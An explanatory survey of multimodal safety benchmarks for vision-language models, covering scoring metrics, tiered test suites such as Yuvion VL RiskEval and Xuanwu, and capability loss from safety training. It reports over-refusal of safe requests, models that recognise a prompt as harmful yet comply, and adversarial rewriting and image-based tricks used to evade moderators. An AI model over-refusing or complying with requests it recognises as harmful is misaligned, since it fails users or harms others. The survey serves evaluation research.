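# Tiered benchmark suites for multimodal safety: general, safety-specific and business tests

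## Terms and measures needed to read a multimodal safety score

A multimodal safety benchmark suite is a collection of tests that measure how an AI model handles harmful material when images and text appear together. These models, called vision-language models (VLMs), take images and text as input and answer in text. People use them as chat assistants, and companies also use them to moderate content, because social networks and online marketplaces receive far more posts and listings than their staff can read. For example, a VLM can look at a product photo and its caption and decide whether the listing breaks a rule. Some VLM developers now publish their results in three tiers: public tests of general ability, safety tests, and tests built from the company's own business. Nearly every result is a percentage, but similar percentages can measure quite different things.

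A typical VLM has three parts, and *Yuvion VL* (Yuvion Team, 2026) describes this design for Alibaba's own content-safety model. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A small connecting network maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the words of the prompt as one sequence and writes text. Because a safety verdict from such a model is also text, the same model can answer a request or judge it, depending on the prompt.

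### Harm that only the combination carries

A photo of a skunk and the caption "love the way you smell today" are each inoffensive alone, but together they make an insult. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) used this mild example in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* to explain a test set they built at Facebook. For hateful memes in the set, annotators looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that made the meme harmless. In the example, replacing the skunk with roses turns the caption into a compliment, and changing the caption to say that skunks have a very particular smell turns the meme into a statement of fact. A model that reads only the caption must give the skunk and roses versions with this caption the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

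*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, applies the idea systematically. Human annotators graded each image alone, each text alone and the pair together as safe, borderline or unsafe. That gives 27 possible patterns, of which 17 occurred in practice. Models labelled about 90% of pairs correctly when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe. When the image and text were each safe but the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. An average over all patterns hides this gap. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had graded both the image and the text correctly on their own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these accuracies may well have changed since.

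### Respondent and classifier

A tester can evaluate a VLM as a respondent or as a classifier. As a respondent, the model receives a harmful request, often with an image, and the tester checks whether it complies. As a classifier, the model receives an item with instructions to label it, and the tester checks whether the label is correct.

Guard models serve only as classifiers; they judge whether content is safe and do not converse. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA guard model that reads a user's text, along with any image and assistant reply. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the operator wants it, a list of violated categories. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the image, the request and the response because their safety can differ. A user can ask something harmful about an innocent picture, and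 an assistant can meet a harmful request with a safe refusal.

A model can recognise that a prompt is harmful and still help with it, although the two abilities, recognising harm and declining to help, are surely related. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes the most direct check for this, on text alone. It took harmful prompts from a public moderation dataset, asked a model whether each was unsafe, and then let the same model answer the prompt with no added safety instructions. For about 5% of the harmful prompts, the model called the prompt unsafe and then produced a harmful answer anyway. On a service with many users, even that small share would amount to many harmful answers.

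A model's response to images depends heavily on factors other than recognition, including the instruction it receives and the form of answer requested. Palaskar and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 the same image-text pairs under two instructions. The model refused 90.8% of the unsafe pairs when the instruction stressed harmlessness and 53.9% when it stressed helpfulness. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests. One version of each request asked for an answer in words, and the other asked the model to mark a point or draw a box on the image. Averaged over five VLMs, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the marking version, depending on the domain.

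A high refusal rate can be misleading too. Gemini 1.5 also refused 34.7% of the safe pairs under the instruction that stressed harmlessness, so some of its 90.8% came from a general tendency to refuse. When a guard model screens requests before the responding model, a refusal may come from either one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares two guarded systems that refused 100 and 91 of 100 requests, where one guard blocked 99 requests and the other blocked none.

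So each score has to be reported with the benchmark's role, which is easy to lose track of because developers sometimes move a benchmark from one role to the other. For instance, the Yuvion Team ran some public safety tests as a plain safe-or-unsafe labelling task, and they warn that the resulting scores do not reproduce the original metrics.

### From counts to percentages

Classifier scores are all calculated from four counts, which make up the confusion matrix. In safety work, the "positive" class is usually the unsafe one. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe item that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe item that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a safe item that it lets through.

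Suppose a test has 100 unsafe and 100 safe images. Model A flags 80 of the unsafe images and 10 of the safe ones. Model B flags 95 of the unsafe images and 40 of the safe ones. The last column shows a baseline that flags every image.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | count | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| False negatives | count | 20 | 5 | 0 |
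| False positives | count | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| True negatives | count | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 85.0% | 77.5% | 50.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 88.9% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| Recall, or detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10.0% | 40.0% | 100.0% |
| F1, unsafe class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 84.2% | 80.9% | 66.7% |
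| F1, safe class | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 85.7% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| Macro F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | 85.0% | 76.8% | 33.3% |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the model labels correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, which a human reviewer will notice when checking the flags. Recall on the unsafe class, also called the detection rate, is the share of unsafe items that the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the model flags, and it measures over-blocking. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare category of violation counts as much as a common one.

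B has a higher detection rate than A, and flagging everything has a higher rate than both. A has the best accuracy and the best F1 of either kind. Both rankings are valid because platforms use flags differently. A platform whose staff check every flag might prefer B, but one that deletes posts automatically probably would not. Without a false-positive rate, a detection rate doesn't show whether a model recognizes unsafe content or just flags too much. On a balanced test, a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 67% on the unsafe class.

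A score depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items as well as the formula. On a test with only unsafe items, accuracy and recall are equal. If recall and false-positive rate stay fixed, precision falls as unsafe items become rarer. When one class dominates, even a useless model can have high accuracy. One test set in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), a study of errors in guard models, has 282 harmful responses and 1,406 harmless ones. A model that called every response harmless would be 83% accurate on this set but detect no harmful responses, and its macro F1 would be about 45%. Measures in the same table can also cover different items. On another of the study's test sets, the detection failure rate covers the 394 harmful responses, while F1 covers all 852 responses.

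Many classifiers produce a probability, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an item counts as unsafe. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks a VLM's answer as the model writes it. At a threshold of 0.8, the detector had a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.920, which give the reported F1 of 0.902. A lower threshold would catch at least as many unsafe answers and raise at least as many false alarms.

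For the respondent role, the usual measure is attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. A lower ASR is better, but some developers, including Ma and colleagues, report 100 minus ASR so that a higher figure always means a safer model. Another language model often judges what counts as compliance, and its mistakes affect the score. Palaskar and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge.

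ASR has the same flaw as detection rate, since a model that refuses every request gets a perfect 0%. XSTest, a text-only benchmark, addresses this by mixing 200 harmful prompts with 250 harmless ones that resemble them. In the scoring that Ma and colleagues use, a needless refusal counts against a model as much as a harmful answer, so a model that refused everything would get 44%. They tested an always-on version of a safety add-on for a nine-billion-parameter VLM. The share of safe responses to harmful requests with manipulated images rose from 94.9% to 100%, but the XSTest score fell from 90.5% to 81.3%. Guard models need a similar check, and Singh and colleagues ran theirs on ordinary exam questions, documents and diagrams, all of which they counted as safe. The guard model wrongly flagged 3.0% on average, mostly documents, some of which look like private records.

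### Unsafe according to whom

Every count above depends on correct labels, which come from a written policy. Kiela and colleagues defined hate speech as an attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or disability. Their exceptions include attacks on terrorist groups and attacks on celebrities that have nothing to do with such characteristics. A model that labelled those memes hateful would lose marks even if it understood them. Recognising what an image shows and judging whether it is acceptable are separate steps, so *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts Across Modalities* (2025) tests them separately, using images of 75 unsafe concepts.

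There is no common standard for what counts as harmful. Singh and colleagues note that each dataset and guard model has its own harm categories, and that the definition of harm also varies with the setting in which a company uses the model. Wang and colleagues ran three existing guard models on the same requests and responses and found that they frequently disagreed. Standards also differ between countries. The Yuvion Team list political symbols and territorial disputes among the things their model must handle, and a map that is unremarkable in one country can be unlawful in another. One practical response is to give the model the rules along with the item. The NVIDIA guard accepts a custom policy, and some benchmarks test whether a model applies the policy in the prompt.

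Even under a single policy, someone must decide how to count borderline cases. Of the 8,187 pairs in VLSU, 3,312 are borderline, for example because they discuss a dangerous subject for educational reasons. Palaskar and colleagues counted these as safe when they needed a two-way score to compare with older benchmarks. Counting them as unsafe would have changed the scores for the same model outputs. People also apply such policies inconsistently. Trained annotators reached 84.7% accuracy on the Hateful Memes test set, and individual annotators reached an F1 of 91% against the majority label on VLSU, so model scores on either benchmark should not be judged against 100%.

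### Who holds the test, and what the model has seen

A public benchmark has items and labels that outsiders can obtain, so they can inspect the labels and run the test on another model. An in-house benchmark stays with the developer. It can match the company's actual work much more closely, but readers have to trust the result because they can't inspect the labels or run the test themselves.

Tests also differ in what the model learned beforehand. In zero-shot testing, the model gets instructions and the item, with no training on that task or its dataset. Palaskar and colleagues tested their classifiers this way. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on labelled examples, which some benchmarks provide. Kiela and colleagues set aside 85% of their 10,000 memes for fine-tuning and kept 10% for the test. For a model fine-tuned on the first portion, this is an in-distribution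 test, because the items are new but come from a familiar source. The model could already have learned the policy, the typical look of the images and the habits of the annotators. An out-of-distribution test uses a source that played no part in training. Wang and colleagues report both kinds for their guard models, using 5,000 held-out items from their own data pipeline for the in-distribution test and, for the out-of-distribution test, the test sets of other benchmarks whose training data they did not use. A good in-distribution score shows that a model has learned a particular task, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles material from elsewhere. Comparing it with another model's zero-shot score compares the training as well as the models.

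Developers report in tiers to answer three questions about a model. The general tier tests whether the model has kept its general ability after safety training. The safety tier tests whether it recognises harm, and the business tier tests whether it can do a specific company's job under that company's rules.

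## How tiered test suites are put together

Yuvion VL RiskEval, the test suite for Alibaba's content-safety model, has 58 benchmarks on three levels that match the general, safety and business tiers. *Yuvion VL* gives no breakdown of the 58, but its result tables cover 23 general sets, 12 safety sets and 23 in-house sets, which add up to that number. A separate table covers another in-house test, on spotting AI-generated images, which would bring the total to 59.

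### Yuvion VL RiskEval, tier by tier

All 23 general sets are public. Thirteen use images and cover areas such as university-level questions, diagrams, counting and visual illusions. The other ten are text-only tests of reading, common sense, mathematics and general knowledge, in Chinese and English.

The team uses this tier as a gate. They compare the safety-trained model with Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose Alibaba model they started from, and allow an average loss of at most 3 percentage points. If the loss is larger, they have to rebalance the data for the later stages of training before the model can move to the safety tier. They also want the model to stay close to Qwen3-VL on each set, but give no numerical limit for this. A model that passes has kept most of what Qwen3-VL could do, but it may still be useless as a moderator.

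The safety tier starts with eight public datasets. Three contain harmful content to recognise, namely hateful memes, tweets with pictures, and photos of harmful objects. Two come from work on guard models. The remaining three cover unsafe images, attempts to trick a chat model with a picture, and evasive product listings. To these the team added four sets of their own about online shopping:

- The logo set asks the model to identify logos that are partly hidden, restyled or deliberately altered.
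- The brand set includes knock-offs and disputes over intellectual property.
- The category set turns on fine distinctions between products, because a platform may allow one item and ban a similar one.
- The price set asks for a plausible price range from a photo, since a luxury bag at a tenth of its usual price is probably counterfeit.

None of these four tests asks whether an image is safe. They test knowledge that a shopping platform's moderators need.

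The public part of this tier uses data that anyone can obtain, which is meant to make results comparable across models. The results are less comparable than they seem, because the team drew its own test sample from four of the eight public datasets. Repeating the measurement on those four also requires the team's list of test items.

For the business tier, the team drew on expert annotations and logs of Alibaba's internal safety work, and describes six groups of tests. Knowledge tests use multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about politically sensitive images, pornography and content rules. Perception tests cover sensitive faces, flags and text inside images. A third group covers AI-generated pictures. Instruction-following tests put a revised rule in the prompt and check whether the model applies it instead of the rule it learned in training. Adversarial tests use metaphor, coded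 language and users who try to manipulate the model over several turns. End-to-end tests copy complete moderation jobs, such as finding and explaining the violation in an item, or identifying goods banned in domestic or cross-border trade.

Success at this level is supposed to justify using the model in Alibaba's own moderation systems. The team also claim that improvements here produce measurable gains on live traffic, but they publish no such measurements.

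Only the general tier has a pass mark. The suite has no minimum detection rate for the safety tier and no maximum false-positive rate for the business tier, so it can rule out a model that has lost its general abilities but not one that moderates poorly. The team may well have such limits internally, but an outside company that wanted to use the model would have to choose its own.

The report is inconsistent about which parts of the project outsiders can get. At the start, the team say they are assessing the risks and plan to release selected models and benchmarks, and they offer early access by e-mail. Later they write as if the models were already open. They describe the shopping sets as open-source in one place and as proprietary in another.

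### Other ways to divide a suite

Pairing public and private tests is older than these suites. Microsoft's 2024 report on Phi-3-Vision, a small VLM, included both public and internal safety tests. Newer designs differ mainly in how many tiers they have and where they put content disguised to get past a filter.

*Yuvion LLM* (Yuvion Team, 2026) describes a text-only sister model. Its suite, Yuvion LLM RiskEval, has 93 benchmarks on four levels, because the team gave adversarial tests a level of their own. The general tier has 33 ordinary tests and three tests of using tools and searching for information. The safety tier has eight public sets on recognising harmful text and 28 on the judgements that guard models make. The adversarial level comes between these public tests and the in-house ones. It covers five kinds of violation, from gambling and fraud to abuse, and each kind counts as one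 benchmark. The last level has 16 in-house sets, of which 11 test particular skills and five copy business tasks.

The adversarial material began as real posts from shopping, social and local-service platforms. A language model helped pick out posts with clear signs of disguise, such as swapped characters, sound-alike words or coded expressions. Five professional moderators then labelled them, with two people judging each post and a third deciding where necessary. The level has a static part, in which the model being tested classifies fairly standard examples of each violation, and a dynamic part, in which an automated attacker rewrites harmful posts and tries to get them past the model without changing their meaning.

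The dynamic score is the share of rewrites that get past the model, multiplied by a rating of how well they keep the original meaning. A lower score is better. If 40% of rewrites got through and they kept three quarters of the meaning, the score would be 30%. The meaning rating prevents an attacker from getting credit for turning a gambling advert into harmless gibberish. It also means that an attacker that preserves meaning poorly makes every model look more robust, so scores from different attackers aren't comparable.

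The separate scores are useful because a model that classifies static examples better can still be easier to evade. Yuvion-8B, the smaller of the two Yuvion text models, classified the static examples better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in all four violation categories other than spam, by 3.6 points on average. But the attacker also did better against Yuvion-8B in all four, with an average score of about 29%, compared with 21% against GPT-5.4. This comparison leaves out spam because the team consider its labels unreliable.

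This kind of weakness is easier to miss in the multimodal suite. Judging by their names, only three of the 21 sets averaged in the business tier deal with adversarial content. A model that scored 30 points lower on those three would lose about 4 points on the tier's average.

In *Xuanwu*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a two-billion-parameter moderation model from Hello Group, a Chinese social-media company. They arrange its abilities in layers, with content understanding as the base for both content moderation and adversarial defence. They test understanding with 16 public benchmarks, seven with images and nine with text only.

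The moderation layer uses 5,881 human-reviewed items in seven categories, including advertising, pornography and normal content. The model answers a separate yes-or-no question for each category, such as whether an item's main purpose is to advertise something. Each category's score is its recall, and the layer's score is their unweighted average. Recall doesn't count false positives, so this average needs a false-positive rate beside it.

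The adversarial layer has 2,504 images whose forbidden text is hard to read because, for example, it is handwritten, warped, tiny or covered by a watermark. Zhang and colleagues measure the share of forbidden characters that the model reads correctly. This tests reading, so a model could copy out every character of a disguised advert and still let the advert through.

NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator presents multimodal safety, custom policies, errors on harmless content and latency side by side rather than in tiers. Latency, the time the guard takes to answer, is important because a guard can delay every message it checks. SingGuard's 2026 report sorts its 35 datasets into six families.

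The table compares the three suites that have explicit levels or layers.

| Suite | Tiers and number of sets | Built by the developer | Public | How scores are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yuvion VL* | General 23; safety 12; business 23 | 4 shopping sets in the safety tier; all business sets | General sets; 8 safety datasets, 4 of them with the team's own test samples | Plain average in each tier; 3-point limit on the average loss in the general tier |
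| *Yuvion LLM* | General 36; safety 36; adversarial 5; business 16 | Adversarial and business sets | General and safety sets | Plain averages; win rates for comparing guard models; mean of two group averages in the business tier |
| Zhang and colleagues | Understanding 16; moderation 1, with 7 categories; adversarial 1, with 8 types of image | Moderation and adversarial sets | Understanding sets | Separate averages for image and text tests; plain average of 7 recalls; recall weighted by type of image |

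### Gate or average

If a developer averages all tiers together, a big gain in detecting pornography can offset a big loss in reading diagrams. A gate prevents this, because a model that fails the general tier fails overall, however well it does in the safety tier. None of the three suites in the table merges general and safety results into one score.

The Yuvion VL gate still relies partly on an average. An average loss of 3 points over 23 sets is 69 points in total, and the model can lose them on any of the sets. It could drop 23 points on each of three sets, stay level on the other 20 and pass. Gains on some sets can also offset losses on others. The limit for individual sets might prevent this if it were a specific number.

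It is also unclear how strictly the team applies the limit. They publish models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in an instruct version, which is trained to answer directly, and a reasoning version, which works through a problem in writing first. Three of the four models are within 3 points of the matching Qwen3-VL model. The 8B reasoning model is about 3.5 points below, so by the published rule it should have gone back for rebalancing. *Yuvion VL* includes it in the safety and business results without mentioning that it exceeded the limit.

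Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the Yuvion paper does not explain why it uses 3 points. A model that loses 2.9 points is hardly better than one that loses 3.1, and a small change in the prompts could reverse their order. Because each model is compared with its own base model, two safety models with the same absolute scores can get different verdicts if one started from a stronger base.

If a model fails and the team adjusts the training data until it passes, the 23 sets have helped to shape the model, even if it never trained on their questions. The final score then slightly overestimates how well the model would do on new tests. This is a minor problem for a check on general ability, but it would be much more serious if a developer used the safety sets in the same way and then reported the result as independent.

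Hello Group's team made at least one important decision with neither a gate nor an overall average. They compared three vision encoders after the middle stage of training:

| Vision encoder | General, images | General, text | Moderation | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternViT-300M | 62.6 | 56.1 | 94.4 | 75.4 |
| AIMv2-Huge | 61.9 | 54.9 | 96.2 | 74.9 |
| SAILViT-Huge | 61.7 | 56.3 | 95.4 | 76.7 |

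A plain average of the four columns would put SAILViT-Huge first by less than half a point, but the team chose InternViT-300M because the other two encoders are twice its size and would cost more to run. That seems sensible, and readers can check it because all four scores are reported. But this approach lets the developer decide what matters after seeing the results, which a gate set in advance makes harder.

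The upper tiers depend weakly on the lower ones, since a model that can't read can't moderate text in images. But lower-tier scores are poor predictors of upper-tier scores. During the middle stage of Xuanwu's training, the average on general image tests rose from 62.3 to 62.6, while the moderation score rose from 57.1 to 94.4 and the adversarial score from 63.8 to 75.4. A general tier can therefore set a minimum standard, but a better general score is no reason to expect better moderation.

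### What equal weights do

A plain average counts every set equally, but the developer still weights the abilities by deciding how many sets to build for each. Judging by their names, six of the 21 sets in the business average of Yuvion VL RiskEval are knowledge quizzes. Knowledge therefore gets twice the weight of adversarial content, although the designers describe the suite as adversarial. The report gives no indication that this ratio reflects how important the two abilities are in Alibaba's work.

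Averaging test sets within groups before combining them can change how models rank. In the business tier of Yuvion LLM RiskEval, the team average the 11 skill sets and the five business sets separately, then take the mean of the two results. Each business set therefore has more than twice the weight of a skill set. On this composite, the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 score 77.2 and 75.2 respectively. If all 16 sets had the same weight, DeepSeek-R1 would lead by 77.2 to 76.2. Both calculations are legitimate, but the team's version suits a buyer who cares mainly about finished moderation jobs, while equal weights favour a model with broad knowledge of the field.

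Weighting by size is another option. Hello Group's overall adversarial score matches an average of the eight image types weighted by their number of images, so handwriting (791 images) counts 13 times as much as long images (60). Hello Group's model does worst on AI-generated images with text blended into them, where it reads only 33% of the forbidden characters, but these make up less than 8% of the test. With equal weights, its overall score would be 77.7% instead of 82.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall by almost as much, from 76.7% to 71.9%, so the gap between them barely changes. Size weights make sense if the mix of images resembles what the platform receives, though Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it does.

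Even with equal weights, a set has more influence on the ranking when models' scores on it are further apart. If two models differ by 2 points on 11 sets and by 60 points on the twelfth, the twelfth contributes 5 points to the difference between their averages, and the other 11 together contribute less than 2. One such set is HOD, the photos of harmful objects in the safety tier of Yuvion VL RiskEval, where scores range from 14 to 99.

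A win rate avoids this problem, and the Yuvion team use one to compare their text models with dedicated guard models. They count how often each model beats each of the others over 51 evaluations, so a large lead on one test counts the same as a narrow one. But even a lead of a tenth of a point, which may be due to chance, counts as a full win. The rate also depends on which models are compared, and adding a few weak ones would raise the rates of the others.

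Developers can also leave test sets out of an average. *Yuvion VL* omits two of the 23 sets from its business-tier average, one on reading text in varied scenes and one on translation, because the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL scored poorly on them. Including them would shrink the 32B instruct model's lead over GPT-5.4 from 6.9 points to 4.6. In *Yuvion LLM*, the overview chart shows a static adversarial score of 94.2 for the 32B model, which excludes spam. Including spam lowers the score to 86.8 and the lead over the best competitor from 3.2 points to 1.2. The reason for excluding spam is plausible, since repetitive but harmless posts look much like it, and the team reports both averages. The reason for dropping the two multimodal sets is weaker, because a low score for the base model doesn't make a test invalid. GPT-5.4 scored 83% on the reading test, while the Yuvion model scored 55%.

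### Where the self-built sets go

The Yuvion team put their four shopping sets in the safety tier, in a table whose title describes the benchmarks as open. The sets could just as well have gone in the business tier, since the description of that tier's perception tests also lists brands, logos, product categories and price tags.

Counting the four shopping sets as business tests instead of safety tests would have changed the results of both tiers. On all 12 sets in the safety tier, the 32B instruct Yuvion model averages 76.9, and the best commercial model, Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-Plus, averages 71.4. On the eight public sets alone, the averages are 80.5 and 64.7, while on the four shopping sets they are 69.6 and 84.8. Moving the shopping sets would have increased the Yuvion model's lead over Qwen3.5-Plus in the safety tier from 5.5 points to about 16, and reduced its lead over GPT-5.4 in the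 business tier from 6.9 points to 3.9.

So placing the shopping sets in the safety tier did not make the team's model look better there, but it did make the average harder to interpret. A third of a score labelled as safety depends on recognising brands, logos, products and prices, which is of little use to a buyer who runs a chat service. Reporting the shopping sets separately would have shown that the model is strong on the public safety datasets and weak at identifying logos.

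The text-only suite is clearer in this respect because the self-built adversarial tests have their own level and their own tables. Readers who distrust tests that a developer wrote for its own model can discount them and still use the results from 36 public safety sets. But the public benchmarks in Xuanwu's suite all test general ability, and every safety result comes from data that Hello Group collected itself. Outsiders can compare Xuanwu's reading and reasoning with those of other small models, but they have no public benchmark for comparing its moderation.

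## General benchmarks: does safety training cost other abilities?

Safety training changes the weights that hold what a model has already learned, so a model that learns to moderate content can get worse at arithmetic or at reading diagrams. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Developers check for these declines by running the same general tests, with the same prompts and scoring rules, on the base model and its safety-trained version.

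Comparing a model before and after safety training isolates the effect of that training better than any other comparison in a tiered suite. The two versions share their architecture, size and original training, so any difference in their scores comes from the safety training or from chance. A comparison with another company's model can't separate the effect of safety training from the effects of these other factors.

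The design still measures the combined effect of all the added training. Alibaba's team taught their model about logos, laws and banned goods as well as how to judge content, and further training on any specialised subject might have weakened its other abilities. Separating the effect of safety training from that of extra training in general would require a third model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary material, which *Yuvion VL* does not include.

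### Four models against their own bases

The table gives the averages for the four Yuvion models and the matching versions of Qwen3-VL on the 23 general tests.

| Model pair | Qwen3-VL | Yuvion VL | Loss | Loss on 13 image tests | Loss on 10 text tests | Tests down by more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B instruct | 80.2 | 77.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 32B instruct | 83.6 | 81.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 9 |
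| 8B reasoning | 81.7 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 32B reasoning | 84.9 | 82.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7 |

Only the 8B reasoning model lost more than the team's 3-point limit, and the excess comes from the text tests. It lost slightly less than the other three models on the image tests. Its individual scores average 78.2, not the published 78.1, so its overall loss is closer to 3.5 points than 3.6.

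These average losses are too large and too consistent to be chance. If a test has 1,000 questions and a model gets 80% right, the standard error of its score is about 1.3 points, so a gap of 1 or 2 points on one test means little. Averaging over 23 tests of that size would bring the standard error of the difference between two models below half a point. Scores also fell in 77 of the 92 comparisons (23 tests for each of four pairs), rose in 14 and stayed the same in one.

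The added training lowered general benchmark scores a little on average. Even with that training, the 32B instruct model scores higher than the 8B instruct model without it, so a company that can afford the larger model can more than make up for the loss.

### What the averages hide

The changes on individual tests vary much more than the averages do.

| Test | What it covers | 8B instruct | 32B instruct | 8B reasoning | 32B reasoning |
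|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | university-level questions with images | −3.3 | +3.3 | −8.2 | −18.2 |
| HallusionBench | visual illusions and false assumptions | −3.8 | −5.5 | −1.8 | +11.6 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science, text only | −2.2 | −1.6 | −16.0 | −0.4 |
| Xiezhi, English | general knowledge, text only | −0.6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | −1.2 |
| WinoGrande | common sense, text only | −7.8 | −9.3 | −11.9 | −9.9 |
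| BLINK | perception across several images | −9.2 | −4.2 | −6.2 | −8.0 |
| MMStar | questions that require the image | −4.5 | −5.0 | −4.7 | −5.8 |

The two most striking changes are in the 32B reasoning pair. MMMU fell from 88.2 to 70.0, and HallusionBench rose from 56.3 to 67.9. Both changes depend on base scores that look doubtful. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Qwen's developers, lists the same base model at 78.1 on MMMU and 67.4 on HallusionBench. On the six other tests that both teams ran on this model, their scores differ by at most 2.5 points. The base MMMU score of 88.2 is also well above the 80.6 that Qwen's developers report for their 235-billion-parameter version.

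If Qwen's own figures were the starting point, the MMMU score would fall by about 8 points instead of 18, and the gain on HallusionBench would shrink to half a point. The average loss would remain 2.6 points because the two corrections cancel out. Qwen's figures are useful only as a check, because the teams used different settings. For instance, Qwen's developers sampled answers with some randomness, while the Yuvion Team mostly avoided it. The Yuvion Team attribute the HallusionBench gain to their safety training, but this claim has little support because the other three pairs lost between 1.8 and 5.5 points on that test.

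The 8B reasoning model's drop on OpenBookQA, from 93.8 to 77.8, is also hard to interpret. The model lost 13 points on the English version of Xiezhi but gained 1 point on the Chinese version. The 8B instruct model from the same family kept nearly all of its score on both OpenBookQA and English Xiezhi. The reasoning model may have lost some of its ability to use knowledge in English, or it may have given more answers in a format the scoring program could not read. Only its written answers could show which happened. The difference matters to a buyer because a developer can often fix an output format more easily than restore lost knowledge.

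Losses that recur in all four pairs are better evidence that safety training weakens other abilities. On average, scores fell by almost 10 points on WinoGrande, 7 on BLINK, 6 on TAL-SCQ5K (a Chinese school mathematics test) and 5 on MMStar. *Yuvion VL* names BLINK and MMStar as the notable regressions but omits WinoGrande, which fell further. The drop on BLINK is surprising for the instruct models, because their training included comparing groups of similar images.

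Two tests of ordinary abilities outside the general tier also show losses. The 8B and 32B instruct models each lost about 8 points against their base models on translation and about 3 on reading text in varied scenes. The team left both tests out of the business average. The general tier also has no tests of video, long documents or operating a computer, so any losses there are unknown. Qwen's developers tested all three on the base models.

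### Where in training the losses arise

The losses seem to have arisen while the models were learning from captions and labelled examples, before reinforcement learning, the last stage for the reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives rewards for good ones. When the Yuvion Team trained a reasoning model this way on safety data, its safety average rose from 84.2 to 85.6 and its general average from 65.3 to 65.9. In another experiment, they added reinforcement learning on public guard-model data. The model's scores on three guard benchmarks rose by 4 to 19 points, and its general average rose from 69.3 to 69.7. These averages aren't comparable with the 23-test averages.

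How a developer presents those examples can matter a great deal. The instruct models learned to distinguish similar images by training on groups of pictures that the base model tended to confuse. To stop the model from relying on an image's position in the group, the team shuffled the pictures and mixed in ordinary single-image examples. Without these precautions, accuracy on GQA, a public test of reasoning about images, was 51.4% instead of 70.2%. Accuracy on a fine-grained recognition test, the kind of task the training was meant to improve, was also lower, at 72.6% instead of 84.7%.

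Another precaution is to keep training the model on general data. Hello Group's team did this in the middle stage of training Xuanwu, which used about 2.8 million examples. Zhang and colleagues report that 1.75 million of these came from the earlier general training data, and only about 900,000 dealt with moderation or disguised spam. Xuanwu's general image average rose slightly during that stage, but because the rise reflects the whole mixture, it is little evidence of what the moderation examples would have done alone.

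Hello Group's headline comparison is weaker evidence that Xuanwu retained its general abilities. The finished model averages 67.90 on seven general image tests, against 64.27 for InternVL 3.5 2B, a public model of similar size. But Zhang and colleagues built Xuanwu from an existing vision encoder and language model, not from InternVL, and trained it on about 18.6 million image-text examples before introducing moderation data. Better general training could account for the whole 3.6-point lead, and Xuanwu could even have lost several points to moderation training and still finished ahead. The comparison does show that a specialised model can be competitive for its size, which may be all a buyer needs to know.

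### Do safety scores just follow general ability?

General ability could also distort scores in the safety tier. A more capable model might score higher on a safety test only because it is better at reading the questions, or lower because it is better at carrying out harmful requests.

In *SafeBench*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 21 VLMs on 2,300 harmful image-text requests, 100 for each of 23 kinds of risk. Language models generated candidate requests and rated them for harmfulness and for whether a VLM could realistically answer them. Five language models then discussed each VLM's answer and agreed on whether it was harmful. A weak model may look safe on such a test because it can't work out what the picture shows and gives a useless answer, while a strong model has to recognise the harm and refuse.

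In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on many safety benchmarks track general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability and put them on a common scale. Using principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, and each model's value on it became its capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher meant safer. They measured the match with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

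| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Jailbreaks, three methods | resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
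| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

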